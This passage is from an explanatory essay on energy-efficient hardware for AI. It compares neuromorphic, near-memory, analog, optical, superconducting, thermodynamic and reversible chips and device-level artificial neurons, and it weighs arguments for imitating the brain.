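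In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a more useful test, adapting a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as conventional language models on a small Nvidia GPU, with half the energy. Language modeling is a practical task, but the energy saving is modest and the model is tiny by current standards.

SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors, so researchers can program it to simulate many kinds of neuron. In 2023, Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues used it to run a language model whose neurons send messages only when their activity crosses a threshold. The model performed as well as an LSTM, an older kind of network, and the chip used less energy than conventional hardware when processing one request at a time.

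The main obstacle for all these chips is software. Developers designed today's best models for GPUs, which are fastest when every neuron does the same thing at once. Converting such a model so that its neurons send few messages can reduce its accuracy, but the chip loses its advantage if they send many.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory close to the arithmetic but doesn't use spikes. Each of its 256 cores stores its own weights, and the chip has no outside memory to fetch them from during a calculation. In 2023 IBM reported that the chip recognised 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology.

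In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, and each user waited less than a millisecond for the next token. IBM calculated that this was about 73 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU produces when responding as fast as it can.

NorthPole's advantage disappears if the GPU's users can wait. Qwen 3 32B, which has about ten times as many weights, used 0.151 joules per token on a B200 GPU processing 512 requests at once. That is 0.005 joules per billion weights, compared with 0.008 for NorthPole. The comparison is rough, because the B200 benefits from newer manufacturing and NorthPole uses less precise numbers. But it suggests that nearby memory saves energy mainly when users need a quick answer.

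NorthPole is limited by its memory capacity. The memory on its chips takes up much more space per bit than the memory beside a GPU. At the same number of weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need about 5,300 chips, which together would draw more than 200 kilowatts.

Another approach is to put simple processors inside the denser memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* estimates that this could reduce the energy for one example operation from 3,010 trillionths of a joule to 170. The arithmetic would take twice as much energy, but moving the data would take one-twentieth as much. These figures were calculated for a single operation, not measured on a system running a model.

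### Analog arithmetic and the price of conversion

Some designs go further and do arithmetic inside the memory array, as *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) describes. Each memory device stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through it. The input is applied as a voltage, and the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the device multiplies the input by the weight. Currents from many devices then add together in a shared wire.

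In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM built an analog chip with 35 million such devices. It performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Five of the chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as the digital version. The analog chips did most of the multiplications, but other hardware did some of the remaining steps, so the efficiency figure doesn't cover a complete speech recogniser.

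The rest of the computer is normally digital, so an analog array needs converters at both ends. Suppose that an array has n rows and n columns, that each device uses 1 fJ per multiply-accumulate, and that converting each input takes 200 fJ and each output 2,000. (These are plausible round numbers, not measurements of a particular chip.) The array does n² multiply-accumulates with n inputs and n outputs, so the average energy is:

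1 + (200 + 2,000)/n fJ per multiply-accumulate

The digital arithmetic units described earlier take 77 fJ.

| Size of array | Energy with conversion | Advantage over 77 fJ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 70 fJ | 1.1 times |
| 256 × 256 | 9.6 fJ | 8 times |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3.1 fJ | 25 times |

The device alone is 77 times more efficient than the digital arithmetic, but conversion removes almost all of that advantage in the smallest array. A larger array performs more multiplications per conversion, but each output is a sum of more numbers, so keeping the same detail requires more precise converters, which use more energy. Noise also adds up, and in some materials the stored conductances drift after being set.

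The analog array also never fetches its weights, an advantage the table leaves out. A digital chip serving one user could spend hundreds of times more energy fetching weights than doing arithmetic. As with NorthPole, the case for analog memory is strongest where batching is impossible.

### Light and superconductors

The brightness of light can represent a number. A partly transparent element multiplies that number by the fraction of light it lets through, and a detector adds up the light from many elements. The light reaches the detector without having to charge a wire.

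In a 2022 optical experiment, Tianyu Wang and colleagues recognised handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using, on average, less than one detected photon per multiplication, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is about 80 times the Landauer limit for one bit, but it includes only the energy of the light, not that used by the electronics that prepared the inputs and read the result.

A more complete optical processor looks much less efficient. In 2025 Sufi Ahmed and colleagues at Lightmatter described one that ran standard image and language networks with accuracy close to that of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. An H100 is rated at 1.4 trillion per joule for 16-bit numbers. Lightmatter's processor meets more of the test's requirements than most alternatives because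 it did useful tasks at a known accuracy. It also shows that the electronics around the light can use most of the energy. Optical parts are also much larger than transistors, and light is difficult to store.

Superconducting circuits lose even less energy each time they switch. At very low temperatures, some metals carry current without resistance, and devices called Josephson junctions can switch with a tiny pulse. In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions. Each junction used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, compared with at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules for switching an ordinary logic gate, according to Ho and colleagues.

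That is an advantage of about 70,000 times, but the processor works at 4.2 kelvins. An ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvins would need 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, and a real one may need 1,000. With a real refrigerator, each operation uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in total, and the advantage shrinks to about 70 times. The Yokohama group estimated 80 times.

A seventyfold saving would still be valuable, but that figure applies to single switches, not a useful task. Junctions are much larger than transistors, and engineers haven't found a dense superconducting memory. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about four million times as many parts as the Yokohama processor. If the weights had to come from ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, moving them would again use most of the energy.

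### Chips that use noise or recover their energy

Digital chips use energy to suppress noise, then use more to generate random numbers for programs that need them. A thermodynamic chip uses the noise directly. Its basic circuit flips randomly between 0 and 1, and a control voltage makes one value more likely. When many of these circuits influence one another, the pattern they settle into can be a sample from a complicated probability distribution, such as the distribution of plausible small images.

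In 2025 the company Extropic estimated that such a system could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It had built and tested small random circuits, but it only simulated the full system. Denis Melanson and colleagues at Normal Computing built a working machine with eight noisy cells on a circuit board, and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices. Neither result shows how much energy a large machine would use. Demand for such machines may also be limited, because most of the work in current language models is multiplying matrices, and only the choice of the next token is random.

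Reversible computing saves energy by returning it to the power supply. An ordinary circuit applies its full voltage to a wire at once and loses about ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage instead rises slowly over a time T, the loss is only about:

(RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance. If T is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as the ordinary one, and if it takes twice as long, it loses half as much again. To go below the Landauer limit, the program also has to avoid discarding intermediate results, usually by running some of its steps backwards to clear them.

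The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of its energy. The company hopes for a 4,000-fold improvement in efficiency in 10 to 15 years, but the test chip didn't run an AI model. One obstacle is cost, because a circuit that runs ten times slower needs ten times as many copies to do the same work, and an H100 already sells for ten times what its electricity costs. Power supplies that recover the charge also lose some energy.

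### Neurons made from one or a few devices

An ordinary digital chip uses many transistors to imitate one neuron. In 2025 several groups instead built each artificial neuron around a single device whose physics reproduces some of a neuron's behavior.

Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron using protein nanowires, tiny conducting fibres that a bacterium grows. The fibres help metal ions form a conducting path at a very low voltage, and the path then breaks, somewhat as an ion channel opens and closes. The neuron produced pulses of about 0.1 volts, close to those of living neurons. Earlier artificial neurons typically needed about ten times that voltage. Its energy per spike and its timing, on a scale of milliseconds, also matched those of living cells. When the team connected it to heart cells, it responded to their signals.

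At the University of Southern California, Joshua Yang and colleagues built a neuron from one transistor, one resistor and one diffusive memristor, a device in which silver ions drift together to form a conducting path and then spread out again. Stacking the parts let the neuron fit in about the area of one transistor. It used around a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per spike, and they expect smaller versions to use much less. They tested a network only in simulation, based on the device's behaviour. Mario Lanza's group in Singapore made a single standard silicon transistor behave like a neuron or a synapse, with the advantage that existing factories can already make that transistor.

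These measurements of individual devices leave out most of the energy a brain-sized machine would need. If 86 billion neurons each fired 0.7 times per second and used a picojoule per spike, they would draw only 0.06 watts. But their spikes would have to reach 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Ho and colleagues put the energy of sending one bit across a chip at 0.6 picojoules. Sending a separate message to every synapse 0.7 times per second would therefore take 42 to 420 watts, at least 700 times as much as the neurons use. Designers could group the messages, but a more efficient neuron would still save very little. Matching a neuron's millisecond timing may also be a disadvantage in a machine whose other parts are a million times faster.

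### Should engineers imitate the brain?

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues argue in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) that neurobiology is a rich and neglected source of ideas for saving energy, because evolution has favoured efficient brains. They point to neurons that are mostly silent, connections that are mostly local, and dendrites that process signals before the cell passes anything on.

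They also reproduce a comparison in which the energy of a dense accelerator rises with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's rises linearly. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling both layers quadruples the number of weights. A brain avoids this because each neuron has only several thousand synapses, however large the brain is. This is a good argument for sparse connections, but using them doesn't require imitating cells. Mixture-of-experts models, which run on GPUs, already use only some of their weights for each token.

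Some of the evidence for imitating the brain is weaker than it looks. Chiel and colleagues say that the brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer, but this comparison ignores how much work each does. They also cite an estimate that mimicking the brain's computations would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They take this as a sign of the brain's efficiency, but it also shows how wasteful it can be to copy a brain in detail on hardware unsuited to the task.

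In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, Hasler and Marr (2013) estimated that biology was 8 to 9 orders of magnitude more efficient than a "power efficiency wall" for digital chips, and thought analog circuits could close the gap. If we count one operation per spike at each synapse, digital chips in ordinary use are now within one or two orders of magnitude of the brain's efficiency. So some of the original gap must have come from counting more of the brain's activity as operations, and some from underestimating digital chips.

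Olin-Ammentorp accepts that companies are already making multiplication more efficient without help from biology, and suggests borrowing other things from the brain: dense memory next to the computing, learning during use, and fewer conversions between analog and digital signals. Critics compare imitating the brain to gluing feathers to an aeroplane's wings. Aeroplanes carry hundreds of people across an ocean without flapping, because engines and metal allow a different solution from muscle and bone. He answers that birds still did some jobs better for a long time. Carrier pigeons delivered small parcels that no aeroplane could deliver economically until drones arrived.

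The two sides disagree mostly about which of the brain's features solve problems that chips also have. Spikes may solve a problem that chips don't have. A small voltage fades as it travels along an axon, so neurons send long-distance messages as full-sized pulses. A wire on a chip can carry an 8-bit number as eight bits, whereas a neuron that expressed the same 256 levels by its number of spikes would need up to 255 of them. Spike timing can carry more information, but then the receiver has to measure the timing. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 used spikes, but its later NorthPole chip dropped them while still keeping memory close to the computing units.

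Dendrites are a better candidate, because chips also spend much of their energy on communication. Wu and colleagues found that their branched artificial neurons, which send as few as a quarter of the usual number of signals to the next layer, still matched ordinary ones in networks with 15% of the weights, and in further tests on speech recognition and other types of network. They cite figures in which fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, so sending fewer signals could save a lot of energy. But each branched neuron also has to distribute its output to more branches, which offsets some of the saving. Wu and colleagues estimated the effect from the length of the connections and the number of signals, and nobody has measured it on a chip.
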